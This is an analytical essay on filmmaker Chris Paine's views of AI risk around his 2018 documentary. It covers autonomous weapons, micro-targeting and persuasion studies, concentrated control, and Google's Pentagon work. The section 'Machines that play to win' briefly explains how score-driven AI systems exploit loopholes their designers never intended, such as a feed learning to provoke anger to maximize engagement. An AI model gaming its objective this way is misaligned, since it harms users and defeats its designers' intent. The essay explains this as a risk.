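# Chris Paine's views on AI risk in interviews about "Do You Trust This Computer?"

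## Who Chris Paine is, why he made the film, and where he spoke about it

Chris Paine is an American documentary director and environmental activist. He became known for *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, which premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in 2006, and its sequel, *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011). In 2018 he released *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary about artificial intelligence and especially its dangers. He discussed the subject in a handful of interviews and wrote one short statement about it. These are the sources for his own views, since the film consists largely of other people talking.

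According to the biography with his *Director's Statement* on the film's website, Paine grew up in Silicon Valley, studied in New York and lives in Los Angeles. In 1984 he and a high-school classmate founded Mondo-tronics, which designed a moving part for the Mars Pathfinder mission and ran a shop for robot builders. Ten years later he founded Internet Outfitters, which became part of Commerce One in 2000. In his Guardian interview article *Do you trust your computer?*, Charles Bramesco (2018) adds that the sale came before the dot-com crash and that Paine kept studying the sector afterwards. Paine also campaigned against nuclear tests in Nevada and joined the board of Friends of the Earth.

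When Vanessa McMahon asked Paine how he had started in documentaries, in *Interview with Writer/Director Chris Paine for 'Do You Trust this Computer'*, he mentioned making films with school friends, temp jobs in Hollywood, training as an actor, and "chasing my passion as an activist". He did not mention AI research. He came to the subject as a filmmaker and self-described "technophile", so his statements deserve the weight given to those of a well-informed layman who had spent three years on the topic.

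### The film and its release

*Do You Trust This Computer?* runs 78 minutes, though Paine told McMahon 76. He also told her that editing took a year and that the team had gathered hundreds of hours of interviews. The press kit from the production company, Papercut Films (2018), lists 26 cast members, including Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Jerry Kaplan of Stanford; and Jonathan Nolan, one of the makers of the television series *Westworld*. Paine and Tiffany Asakawa were the executive producers. McMahon's title calls Paine "writer/director", but the press kit credits the script to Mark Monroe, which is another reason not to attribute the film's wording to Paine.

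The film came out on 5 April 2018 and premiered at the Monica Film Center in Los Angeles, according to Digital Trends' *Documentary ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ free to stream* (2018). On 6 April Musk told his Twitter followers that they could watch it free until Sunday night and that he was paying for this himself. He paid to show a finished film, which does not make him a producer or Paine his spokesman, though the publicity made their roles less clear. Musk's tweet, "Nothing will affect the future of humanity more than digital super-intelligence", became the film's best-known advertisement. Digital Trends quoted Musk at some length and included one quip from Nolan, but it did not quote Paine.

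After the free weekend, viewers could rent the film from its website, for $3.99 by that summer. At about that time Messenger Mountain News, a local paper in Topanga, California, reported that the site had drawn 14 million visitors and the film 1.4 million viewings. Those figures came from the producers, and the paper didn't specify how much of the film a person had to watch to count as a viewing. The film had its European premiere on 2 June. Its New York run began on 17 August at Cinema Village and lasted until the 23rd, according to Flick Filosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*. The American digital release came on 21 August. Musk had done most of the talking around the April release, and Paine gave his first substantial interview and his written statement during this second launch.

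Superintelligence, the word in Musk's tweet, means a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, defined it more loosely for Fortune as a form of AI even smarter than humans. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, rather than one narrow task such as playing chess. Such a system could still fall well short of superintelligence. Neither existed when the film came out.

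Paine used these terms loosely. He mentioned AGI to McMahon in passing, in a list of things he wanted governed, but didn't define it. When The Pitt News, the University of Pittsburgh's student newspaper, asked him to define AI in its *Q&A*, he said that the idea changes with every generation, and that a chess-winning computer would have qualified in the 1830s. He offered two definitions: machines that can "think and problem-solve on their own", and the Turing test, by which a machine counts as intelligent if a user cannot tell it from a human. He also counted an aircraft's autopilot as a simple AI. So when Paine speaks of "AI" or "this technology", he may mean anything from an autopilot to a superintelligence.

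### Hawking, the open letter and the aims of the film

Paine's fullest account of why he made the film comes from the same Pitt News interview, a year after the release. He said he came to artificial intelligence through reading the late physicist Stephen Hawking, who had been talking about the existential threat of superintelligence. His first reaction was disbelief: "Really? That seems unlikely. What's he nervous about?" He already knew about the privacy problems around Google, but he did not know "the story of superintelligence" or understand how powerful algorithms had become at targeting messages and at "computational propaganda", the use of software to spread political persuasion online. After looking into it, he concluded that "this technology could accidentally overwhelm us". He thought it was time to inform people so that everyone could have a say, "or try to have a say", in where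 the technology was going.

Paine says that he changed his mind but gives little of his reasoning. Halfway through, his answer moves from Hawking's warning about machines that outthink people to the algorithms that target messages, which were already in use in 2018 and were not superintelligent. He presents both as things he learned and does not say which influenced him more. The word "accidentally" implies neither a hostile machine nor a villain behind it.

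It is uncertain which of Hawking's warnings Paine had in mind, because he named no text and broke off "I was reading Stephen Hawking" to say that Hawking "was talking about" the threat. Hawking had warned about AI several times by then. In a 2014 post for the Huffington Post, which Messenger Mountain News quotes, he called AI "potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity" and complained that little serious research on the problem was going on outside small non-profit institutes. Early in 2015 he signed an open letter urging caution in the use of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had drafted it. That July, Fortune (2015) reported, he was taking questions from the public on Reddit about the letter's subject. Fortune also noted his view that AI could help to end disease and poverty, so in those years he was worried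 about the technology but not opposed to it.

The connection with Hawking dates back at least to the film's release. The film is dedicated to him; he had died in March 2018, three weeks before the premiere. In the director's statement that August, Paine wrote that he had wanted to explore the risks that "the late Stephen Hawking" had called existential. CleanTechnica's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* (2018) had remarked that spring, judging from the film, that Paine had clearly been listening to Hawking's warnings. Paine did not tell the story in his own words for another year.

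A second version of the film's origin comes from a summer 2018 Messenger Mountain News interview with Thaddeus Wadleigh, the cinematographer, who had also shot both electric-car films. The article traces the film to the 2015 open letter, which it says a group of leading AI thinkers wrote after a symposium in Puerto Rico that January. This is the reporter's statement, not a quotation from Wadleigh, though he goes straight on to talk about the symposium. The article lists Bill Gates, Musk and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark among those who attended and signed, but the list should be treated with some caution because the article's closing notes date the conference to January 2005. Those notes do connect Musk to the event by quoting the Future of Life Institute's website, which counts his announcement of a $10 million donation among the conference's main results. The article offers no comparable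 evidence for Gates or Tegmark.

The two versions are fairly consistent. Hawking signed the letter, so someone following his warnings in 2015 would have come across it. Wadleigh said that shooting took two and a half years, and Paine told Bramesco in August 2018 that the team had worked on the film for three. Both figures put the start in the second half of 2015, some months after the letter. Paine and Wadleigh were most likely describing the same period, but Paine said his own starting point was Hawking, and only Wadleigh mentioned the letter.

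Wadleigh also recalled that the project changed along the way, which the newspaper summarized as a shift from an exploratory discussion to a cautionary tale. He said the crew had expected to be able to show what advanced AI would look like, but found that nobody knew what form it would take or when it would come. Paine's story of the doubter who became worried describes a similar change, but Wadleigh made the remark about not knowing.

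Elsewhere, Paine described his purpose as a question, but the question varied. He told Bramesco that the team wanted to pick apart things people take for granted and ask, "Which anxieties are well-founded, and what's just fear?" That question allows for the answer that most of the fear is groundless. Four months later, he told McMahon that the idea behind the film was "what are smart people actually afraid of?", which assumes that they are afraid. He was more direct in the director's statement, where he wrote that, having made several films about what smart technology could do for the future, he wanted this one to explore "the shadow side of tech". A film made for that purpose can still be accurate, but it is poorly suited to finding out how much of the anxiety is misplaced.

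Paine also had an artistic motive. He told the Pitt News that the film was "a mash-up of sci-fi and technology" and that he could experiment with the documentary form, since much of what there is to tell about AI comes from the imagination of people who make science fiction. He made the film for cinemas, with an Oscar-winning sound mixer from *Mad Max*, and seemed a little put out that his interviewer had found it on YouTube.

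Paine based much of his own thinking on what the "smart people" he interviewed told him. He told The Pitt News that getting the interviews was "by far the hardest part of this film". People at the top of the field had no time, he said, and they did not want to look overly cautious when so much government money was going into AI. Women had broken into a mostly male profession and were wary of being thought troublemakers, and he gave Rana el Kaliouby, the head of the emotion-recognition company Affectiva, "a ton of credit" for appearing. Most of those who agreed believed in the technology and had built careers on it. When Paine asked them, "Is there anything you'd be concerned about, or is this just hype?", they would admit to being a little concerned about something, which gave him "a little shiver".

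When someone with money and reputation in the field admits to being worried, the admission deserves some weight because it runs against that person's interest. But the question prompts people to name a worry, and almost any thoughtful engineer could name one about almost any technology. The answers show that Paine's interviewees had concerns, but not how likely they thought a disaster was or how the many who declined to appear would have answered.

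### Where he spoke

Nearly everything Paine can be shown to have said about AI is in four written texts. The first is Bramesco's Guardian article of 16 August 2018, which mixes quotation with paraphrase, so some of its stronger sentences are Bramesco's. Blogs have reposted the article with The Guardian's date line, and the Spirituality & Practice review *Do You Trust This Computer?* quotes the "just fear" remark from The Guardian in the same words, which is some evidence that the copies are accurate. The director's statement, signed the same month, is Paine's own writing, but it is promotional and relies heavily on quotations from the film's cast.

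McMahon's interview for filmfestivals.com is dated 10.12.2018, which must mean 10 December, because she refers to November's Napa Valley Film Festival as already over. Paine's answers there are brief, and several are little more than lists. The Pitt News interview is the most conversational of the four. The web version shows no date, but the print edition, The Pitt News' *4-10-19* (2019), has it on the front page under Griffin Lynch's name, dated 10 April 2019, the day before Paine was due to show the film at the university. Pitt Cyber's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), from the institute that hosted the event, confirms that he came and discussed ethics and the impact of AI with three of its scholars, Adam Lee, Michael Madison and Annette Vee, but does not record what he said.

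*Do You Trust This Computer?* (2019), a post on the blog Katherants, reports that Paine said at another screening that the film might have worked better as a series because its subject is so large. This is a listener's paraphrase, and it concerns the film more than AI.

Paine has also discussed AI on radio and podcasts over a much longer period. He was a guest on Film School Radio on 31 August 2018 and on the podcast Mind and Machine in January 2019. On 9 July 2021 he appeared on the podcast of Veritone, a company that sells AI software (*Do You Trust This Computer?*, 2021). In May 2025, Cybercrime Magazine's *Movie Review* (2025) said he had recently been on the magazine's podcast to explain what inspired the film. In the Naad's *The Robotic Disaster*, an undated episode, covers both AI and electric vehicles.

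The blurbs for these programmes are poor evidence of Paine's opinions. Film School Radio's repeats the official synopsis from the press kit almost word for word. Veritone's advertises a discussion of whether AI weapons may need treaties like those for nuclear arms, which sounds like something Paine might argue, but the wording is the host's. His quotable views therefore date from between August 2018 and April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's public release.

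## Which dangers worried him, and on what grounds

### What he called existential

Paine applied the word "existential", which Hawking had used of superintelligence, to several other dangers. In Bramesco's Guardian article, the existential risks he lists are autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision each time), election tampering and hacking, and "overpersonalization". In the director's statement, signed the same month, he wrote that "our film's biggest concern is the existential threat posed by autonomous weapons". Superintelligence is not on the Guardian list, and he only hints at it in the statement, where he calls machines' victories at strategy games "potentially an early harbinger of their dominance".

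Researchers use the term more narrowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in a 2002 paper, and Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* reproduces his definition. A risk is existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People may survive the second kind of outcome. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, gives the example of a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and Alignment Forum gives permanent global totalitarianism. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild. Researchers would call that a global catastrophic risk, a more loosely defined term.

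Of the dangers Paine listed, autonomous weapons come closest to an existential threat. His statement relies on a remark by Stuart Russell, who says in the film that such weapons are by nature weapons of mass destruction because no human has to guide or carry them. One person with a program could do what now takes an army. If Russell is right, a small group could kill a great many people, but that is still some way from extinction. An existential catastrophe would require a further step, such as a war between automated forces that escalates until nobody is left, or a government that nobody can ever overthrow because its weapons carry out every order. Paine wrote that an AI arms race looked more inevitable than ever, but he described neither step.

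Election tampering is a serious harm, but not normally an existential one. Although a stolen election can do lasting damage, there is normally another election, and a country that loses its democracy can regain it. Tampering would become existential only if it helped to install a permanent worldwide regime. Whether hacking is an existential danger depends on the target. An attack on the command system for nuclear missiles could conceivably be one, but an attack on a hospital would not be, even though it is a crime that harms people.

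"Overpersonalization" is the danger furthest from Bostrom's definition. Paine touched on this worry when he told The Pitt News that an algorithm that knows you well is "kinda cool in a way, because it can cater to your interests", and then asked about the flip side. Jonathan Nolan gives a darker version in the film, quoted in Messenger Mountain News. He says Facebook is building a mirrored wall around its users that flatters them until they can hardly tell what is true. That would be bad for politics and probably for the users, but it would end humanity's prospects only if it permanently disabled people's judgment everywhere, and Paine did not argue that it would.

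So Paine used "existential" roughly as people use "grave", and a reader who knows it as a research term will think he was predicting extinction far more often than he was. When McMahon asked him outright whether this was the beginning of the end, he answered, "It's always the beginning of the end or vice versa", and added that these were precarious times.

### Trust and the final decision

Paine answered the question in his film's title when he told The Pitt News: "I don't trust my computer, but I love my computer." He added that he would not tell people to burn theirs. He said people should use these systems as tools and take care not to let them "make the final decisions for us".

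Talking to Bramesco, Paine compared AI with his favourite example, airplane autopilots, which an aviation regulator oversees. The comparison is sensible for someone who wants to keep the technology. Passengers reasonably trust an autopilot they don't understand, because somebody independent has inspected it and a pilot can switch it off. Most of the AI that Paine worried about in 2018 had no independent inspector.

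In April 2019, Paine told The Pitt News about a "Boeing Super Max jet" that was guiding a human being "all the way down to the ground". This was probably a garbled reference to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system responding to a faulty sensor pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it. The American regulator had certified the aircraft, and the pilots nominally had the final decision. The crashes support Paine's distrust of automation but weaken the case for his remedy, since neither certification nor human pilots prevented them.

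His rule also works better for some of his dangers than for others. Firing a weapon takes a specific decision, so it makes sense to insist that a person make it. A news feed involves millions of small choices about what to show, too many for an editor to approve each one. He also didn't apply the rule strictly to the uses he liked. In his director's statement, he praises AI that helps emergency doctors in Maryland interpret medical images, which leaves the doctor in charge, but in the next sentence he praises two Japanese programs that can diagnose early stomach cancer from images alone.

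### Machines that play to win

Another of Paine's worries came from games. He told Bramesco that to a computer, security systems are "just a game". The remark reflects an idea that AI researchers take seriously. A designer gives a system a goal in the form of a score, and the system searches for whatever raises the score, even at the expense of anything the designer cared about but left out. Unlike a person breaking into a bank, a program set to get past a barrier has no information about what the barrier protects, so it will take routes that its makers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

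In a less dramatic example from the film, the psychologist Michal Kosinski says that the AI behind Facebook's news feed had the mission to "maximize user engagement" and achieved it, according to Messenger Mountain News. Nobody needed to instruct it to make people angry or credulous. If angry people stay longer, the system will learn to provoke anger. This is the best reading of Paine's fear that the technology could "accidentally overwhelm us". He also told McMahon that Mary Shelley was right and that our creations "often become our masters", but that comparison fits less well, because Frankenstein's creature turns on its maker out of loneliness and resentment rather than by doing exactly what somebody asked.

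As evidence, the director's statement lists games that computers had learned to win: Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, poker, and the multiplayer video games Quake III Arena and Dota 2. The list shows rapid progress, but it is weaker support for the word "dominance", because a game has fixed rules, a clear score and usually the chance to practise millions of times, and most of life has none of these. Computer security is one area where the comparison works fairly well, since an intruder knows at once whether an attempt has worked. By September 2026, Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, could mention AI systems hacking their way around the internet as one item in a steady run of such news.

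### Who is in charge, and who loses a job

Paine's most pointed complaint was about who controls AI. He told The Pitt News that we cannot leave all this to "five guys at Google, two guys at Facebook, the NSA and China". He was joking about the numbers, but he grouped two companies, an American intelligence agency and a foreign state as if the differences between them hardly mattered. Ordinary users have little say in what any of them does. He had put it more grandly to McMahon, describing his subject as a beast with "a huge amount of electoral, military and economic power and eventually control".

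His specific ground for worrying about China was facial recognition, which the director's statement says the state was using to watch its citizens openly and to pick wanted people out of large crowds. He worried about Google because of how much it knows about people. "AIs know you better than your mother does," he told The Pitt News, calling it the great line from the film. The line is Jerry Kaplan's, but in the director's statement Kaplan says only that it would be "possibly accurate" to credit these systems with more information about a person than that person's own mother has. Paine dropped the "possibly" and replaced having more information about someone with knowing that person better. A company can hold a complete record of someone's movements and purchases and still understand that person less well than a parent does.

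Concentrated control fits the second half of Bostrom's definition better than anything on the Guardian list, except perhaps weapons. A single group that used surveillance and automated force to make itself impossible to remove anywhere in the world would permanently curtail humanity's potential. But Paine never called concentration existential, and his own list includes two rivals, the NSA and China, which makes that outcome seem less likely. He worried both about several powers racing each other and about one power ruling everybody, but he didn't distinguish between these dangers, even though a measure against one may make the other worse.

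Paine discussed jobs briefly. He conceded in the statement that some people expect AI to create more jobs than it takes, but wrote that, according to most reports, a broad range of blue- and white-collar work was under serious threat because replacing workers saves companies money. He named none of those reports in the text, and the reading list beneath it consists of news outlets. His one expert, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, addresses only part of one profession, saying that a 40-year career in reading radiology images "could be a challenge" for new graduates.

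### The argument from worried experts

Paine based his worries mostly on testimony from people in the field. He told The Pitt News that they were reluctant to voice concerns because funding was at stake and women were wary of looking like troublemakers. That reluctance gives him a reason to believe the worries they did admit to, since people do not usually talk down their own business without cause.

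Courts and historians reason similarly about statements against the speaker's interest. But the argument depends on who was speaking, and the film's cast list of 26 is more mixed than Paine's account suggests. At least five of them are writers or journalists with no career in AI to protect. One of the five, James Barrat, was already warning about AI professionally, having published a book in 2013 that said it would be "our final invention", a phrase that also appears in the film's synopsis. Even for someone who runs an AI company, a warning is not always against their interest, because it also signals to investors that the product is powerful.

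The director selected the film's 26 interviewees, so their views can't establish how worried the field was. According to Messenger Mountain News, the filmmakers interviewed several people who had attended the symposium behind the 2015 open letter, and the signatories of such a letter are bound to include worried people. The film also included optimists, such as Ray Kurzweil of Google, who looks forward to superintelligence, and Rana el Kaliouby, who was building software to help autistic children read faces.

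If Paine was right about why some people refused to appear, the film understates the worry, because those with the most to lose stayed off camera. The cast list gives some support to his point about women, since it includes only three among 26 people: el Kaliouby, Christine Fox and Shivon Zilis. But that could also be because the field has few senior women, or because he asked few of them. The refusals alone don't show people's reasons, since some were too busy, as Paine also said, and others may have thought the whole subject was hype.

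The argument's main weakness is that the experts were worried about different things. The director's statement cites a different person for each danger: Russell on weapons, Kaplan on personal data, and Ng on radiologists. Each person's concern is evidence only about their own subject, so Ng's concern for new graduates doesn't support the claim that drones might end civilization, even though adding such concerns together easily produces a general "little shiver". For elections, Paine chose to cite Nolan, a screenwriter, who warned that AI "won't have to actually be that smart to have massively disruptive effects", a claim that has since been tested a good deal.

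### How powerful are targeted messages?

Paine worried about political micro-targeting, which means sending different messages to different people based on data about each of them. His example was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. He wrote of "election tampering by companies like Cambridge Analytica" and said that the experts behind "AI-based political micro-targeting" were already working on new elections. He also wrote that Alexander Nix, the company's former head, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had both faced Congressional hearings after the film's coverage. Zuckerberg testified before Congress in April 2018, but Nix's public questioning took place before a committee of the British Parliament.

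The firm's misuse of data is well established. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook that collected information from those who took it and, without their consent, from their friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The firm combined Kogan's data with data it bought commercially to predict voters' traits. According to Messenger Mountain News, the film shows a presentation in which Nix explains how the company wrote different messages for narrow groups on subjects such as gun rights.

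No one has shown that Cambridge Analytica changed the result of an election. Elizabeth Denham, then Britain's Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament in October 2020, after a long investigation, that the firm had mostly used off-the-shelf analytical tools, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its training data, and that some of its staff were uneasy about its leaders' claims of influence. Paine could not have read Denham's report in 2018, but he could have applied his own test, since the main person vouching for the power of the firm's methods was Nix, who was selling them.

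Much better evidence from 2026 favours Paine on the narrow question of whether a machine can change minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for about a quarter of an hour, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Compared with the control group, the AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and professional canvassers by 6.9. In the last experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for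 the charity raised them by less than 7 pence.

Paine was afraid of algorithms that know us intimately, but the AI's persuasive advantage doesn't seem to depend on knowing its listener. Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of it to the quantity of what the AI wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had had eight hours of coaching. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring directly and did not find that micro-targeted messages persuaded people much more than a single generic one. These findings offer some reassurance about privacy but little about truth, because the participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

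A large effect also doesn't necessarily last. In an earlier study of British opinion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and any effect on giving had disappeared.

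Paine worried about influence that nobody notices. A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, comes much closer to testing this than studies whose participants agreed to be argued with. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of stealth moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open argument, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably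 overstate the danger to democracies.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages in October, sometimes to persuade voters. That is closer to what Paine had in mind, but a few weeks later Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in studies had not appeared in the real world. This may be partly because voters can ignore a text message, while paid participants in an experiment have less reason to do so.

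On this evidence, Paine was right that software could become very persuasive, but wrong, or at least premature, to think that its power came from targeting and that it had already decided elections. One version of his fear is consistent with the stealth experiment. A 1-point shift is small, but it could matter in a close vote if one company's chatbot produced it in most of the electorate at once. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related possibility, which has more to do with the five guys at Google than with Cambridge Analytica. Influence may go to whoever builds the most persuasive systems and decides which positions they will argue for.

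## What he wanted done: regulation, a weapons ban, wider control and public awareness

Paine made his proposals in answers to interviewers and never set out a programme. He gave his longest list in a single sentence in December 2018, when McMahon asked him how people could "at least slow down or retract the process". He proposed a ban on autonomous weapons, democratization of AI, regulation of data and of efforts to build AGI, more women in the field, public education, and "exposure of hidden AI everywhere". He then asked people who liked the film to recommend it and review it online.

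In Bramesco's Guardian article, from August of that year, Paine also wanted Congress to put pressure on companies such as Apple and Google, and people from the arts, ethics and philosophy to take technology jobs. He favoured small personal steps too, such as covering the cameras on one's devices. When The Pitt News asked him in April 2019 what steps would create the best future, he began by saying that he would not turn the machines off, "because we use them all the time".

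McMahon had asked about slowing AI down, but only two of Paine's proposals, the weapons ban and the regulation of AGI, could do that directly. He did not tell her what the regulation should forbid or who should enforce it. The closest example he gave was the aviation regulator he had mentioned to Bramesco.

The personal steps are modest. Covering a laptop's camera stops a hacker from watching its owner, but does not affect what Google learns from the owner's searches, which worried Paine more. His hiring proposals are more interesting. A woman who fears looking like a troublemaker might find it easier to object if she had many female colleagues, and a philosopher on the staff could raise questions that engineers had missed. But these new hires would need enough power to delay or change a product, and Paine did not say how they would get it.

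Bramesco reports that Paine contrasted lawmakers' ignorance with the Copenhagen Letter, a short manifesto addressed to "everyone who shapes technology today". According to the French site Lydra, the letter followed a 48-hour debate among 150 technologists, designers, philosophers, teachers and artists at a Copenhagen festival. Paine wanted roughly this mixture of people in the industry. Techfestival's *The Copenhagen Letter* (2017) calls for putting "humans before business" and rejects "design for addiction, deception, or control". Its signatories promise to hold themselves and each other accountable.

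The letter doesn't mention AI, propose a law or set a penalty for breaking the promise. It is also an odd answer to lawmakers' ignorance, because it says that technology should be governed "by our democratic institutions", which consist largely of lawmakers. Its signatories could teach politicians something and behave better in the meantime, but politicians would still have to govern the technology.

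### A weapons ban that might fail

The ban on autonomous weapons was the only item on his list for which Paine gave a reason. He told McMahon that a ban was worth pursuing "even if that is not successful", because it would "expose it as the menace it is" and people could "maybe better prep for it".

Paine's argument works better if campaigners never get a treaty than if countries sign one and some of them cheat. In the first case, campaigners lose little except time, and the public learns something about the weapons. In the second, the countries that comply may face an enemy with weapons they have given up, and greater public awareness would do little to make up for that. Paine's word "prep" makes the problem worse, since preparing for autonomous weapons could mean building defences against them or building one's own.

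The best reply is that a ban can restrain even countries that never sign it, by stigmatizing the weapon. The usual precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, yet use and trade fell for years afterwards. But since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Stigma seems to restrain governments until they feel seriously threatened, which is also when they are most likely to want autonomous weapons.

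So far, the campaign has failed in the first way. Countries have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. Before a week of talks in Geneva that November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

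They did not succeed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, negotiators announced that countries would "elaborate" an instrument and that a group of experts would report in 2028. The instrument could be binding or optional. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, but Max Tegmark, whom Paine had interviewed for the film, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

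Paine's argument about exposure has held up fairly well. The Pope, the Red Cross and the secretary-general all pressed for binding rules in 2026, so the danger is publicly known. It is less clear that anyone is better prepared. Activists told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own had already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

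Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon adviser on autonomous systems, asks a more practical question in Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, which is whether the United States, Russia and China could agree on any constraints at all, including "rules of the road" and norms of behaviour. A narrow rule that all three kept might prevent more deaths than a full ban that none of them signed. But it would probably attract less attention than Paine expected a failed ban to bring.

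### Access to AI or a say over it

"Democratization of AI" can mean letting more people use the technology, through cheap tools or models that anyone can download. It can also mean giving more people a say over what companies and governments do with it. Microsoft and Google were using the phrase in the first sense when Paine spoke to McMahon, and he didn't tell her which sense he meant.

Paine's other remarks suggest that he wanted the public to have a say in how AI develops, rather than wider access to it. He told The Pitt News that he wanted to "democratize the technology so that everyone can have a say in where it's headed". He objected to a few men at Google and Facebook, the NSA and China being in charge. He did not complain that they kept their software to themselves, and he said everybody was already using it.

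The distinction matters because there is a serious objection to wider access, based on a warning from Russell that Paine included in his own director's statement, about what one person with a program could do. If Russell is right, the more people have powerful AI, the more likely it is that one of them will write that program. Wider access could also defeat the regulation of AGI that Paine asked for in the same sentence. A regulator can inspect a handful of companies with enormous data centres, but it cannot inspect every computer that holds a copy of a downloaded model, or recall the copies if the model proves dangerous.

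Supporters of wider access reasonably reply that it gives the tools to defenders as well as attackers, and that if only a few companies and armies have powerful AI, everyone else must trust them. Paine feared this kind of concentrated control. Their argument is strongest where defence is as easy as attack, as it may be when programmers use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. It is much weaker for weapons, because having a copy of the program doesn't enable a person to stop a swarm of drones.

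The better reply for Paine is that people can have a say over AI without having access to it, just as citizens vote on nuclear power without owning reactors. On this reading his two proposals fit together, since regulation by an elected government is one way for the public to have its say. People would still need to know what the systems do, which is a reason for his "exposure of hidden AI everywhere". Inspectors and journalists could have enough access to examine a model without everyone having a copy. None of this guarantees caution, because voters who feel threatened may want autonomous weapons, and people in China have little say over their government's use of AI whatever Americans decide. Paine may have sensed this difficulty, because he immediately corrected "have a say" to "try to have a say".

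### Whether the outcry made a difference

In his August 2018 director's statement, Paine claimed that awareness and outcry were "making a real difference". Besides greater scrutiny of Facebook, he gave three examples, which have had very different outcomes in the eight years since.

The first was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google joined it in September 2017. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following March. Google then published principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics.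 Paine was accurate in saying that employees had helped to end Google's future participation, though Maven itself continued.

Google's promise lasted nearly seven years, until the company removed its vows on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new principles, Google cited global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Google still says that nobody should use AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Engadget, *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, 2026). But the contract permits "any lawful purpose", and experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*,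 2026) that its wording on such weapons places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

Employees protested again. Nearly 600 signed a letter before the deal, and the number later reached about a thousand, but the company did not give way. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organize. Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori, who had worked on AI for electricity grids, resigned over Google's military work. Her letter urged colleagues to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

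The Pentagon now uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that, according to a Pentagon official, its users had increased from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Another official said that it had helped American forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. Many people work on targets at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone considered each strike, but it raises the question of how much Paine's rule about final decisions would mean at such a pace.

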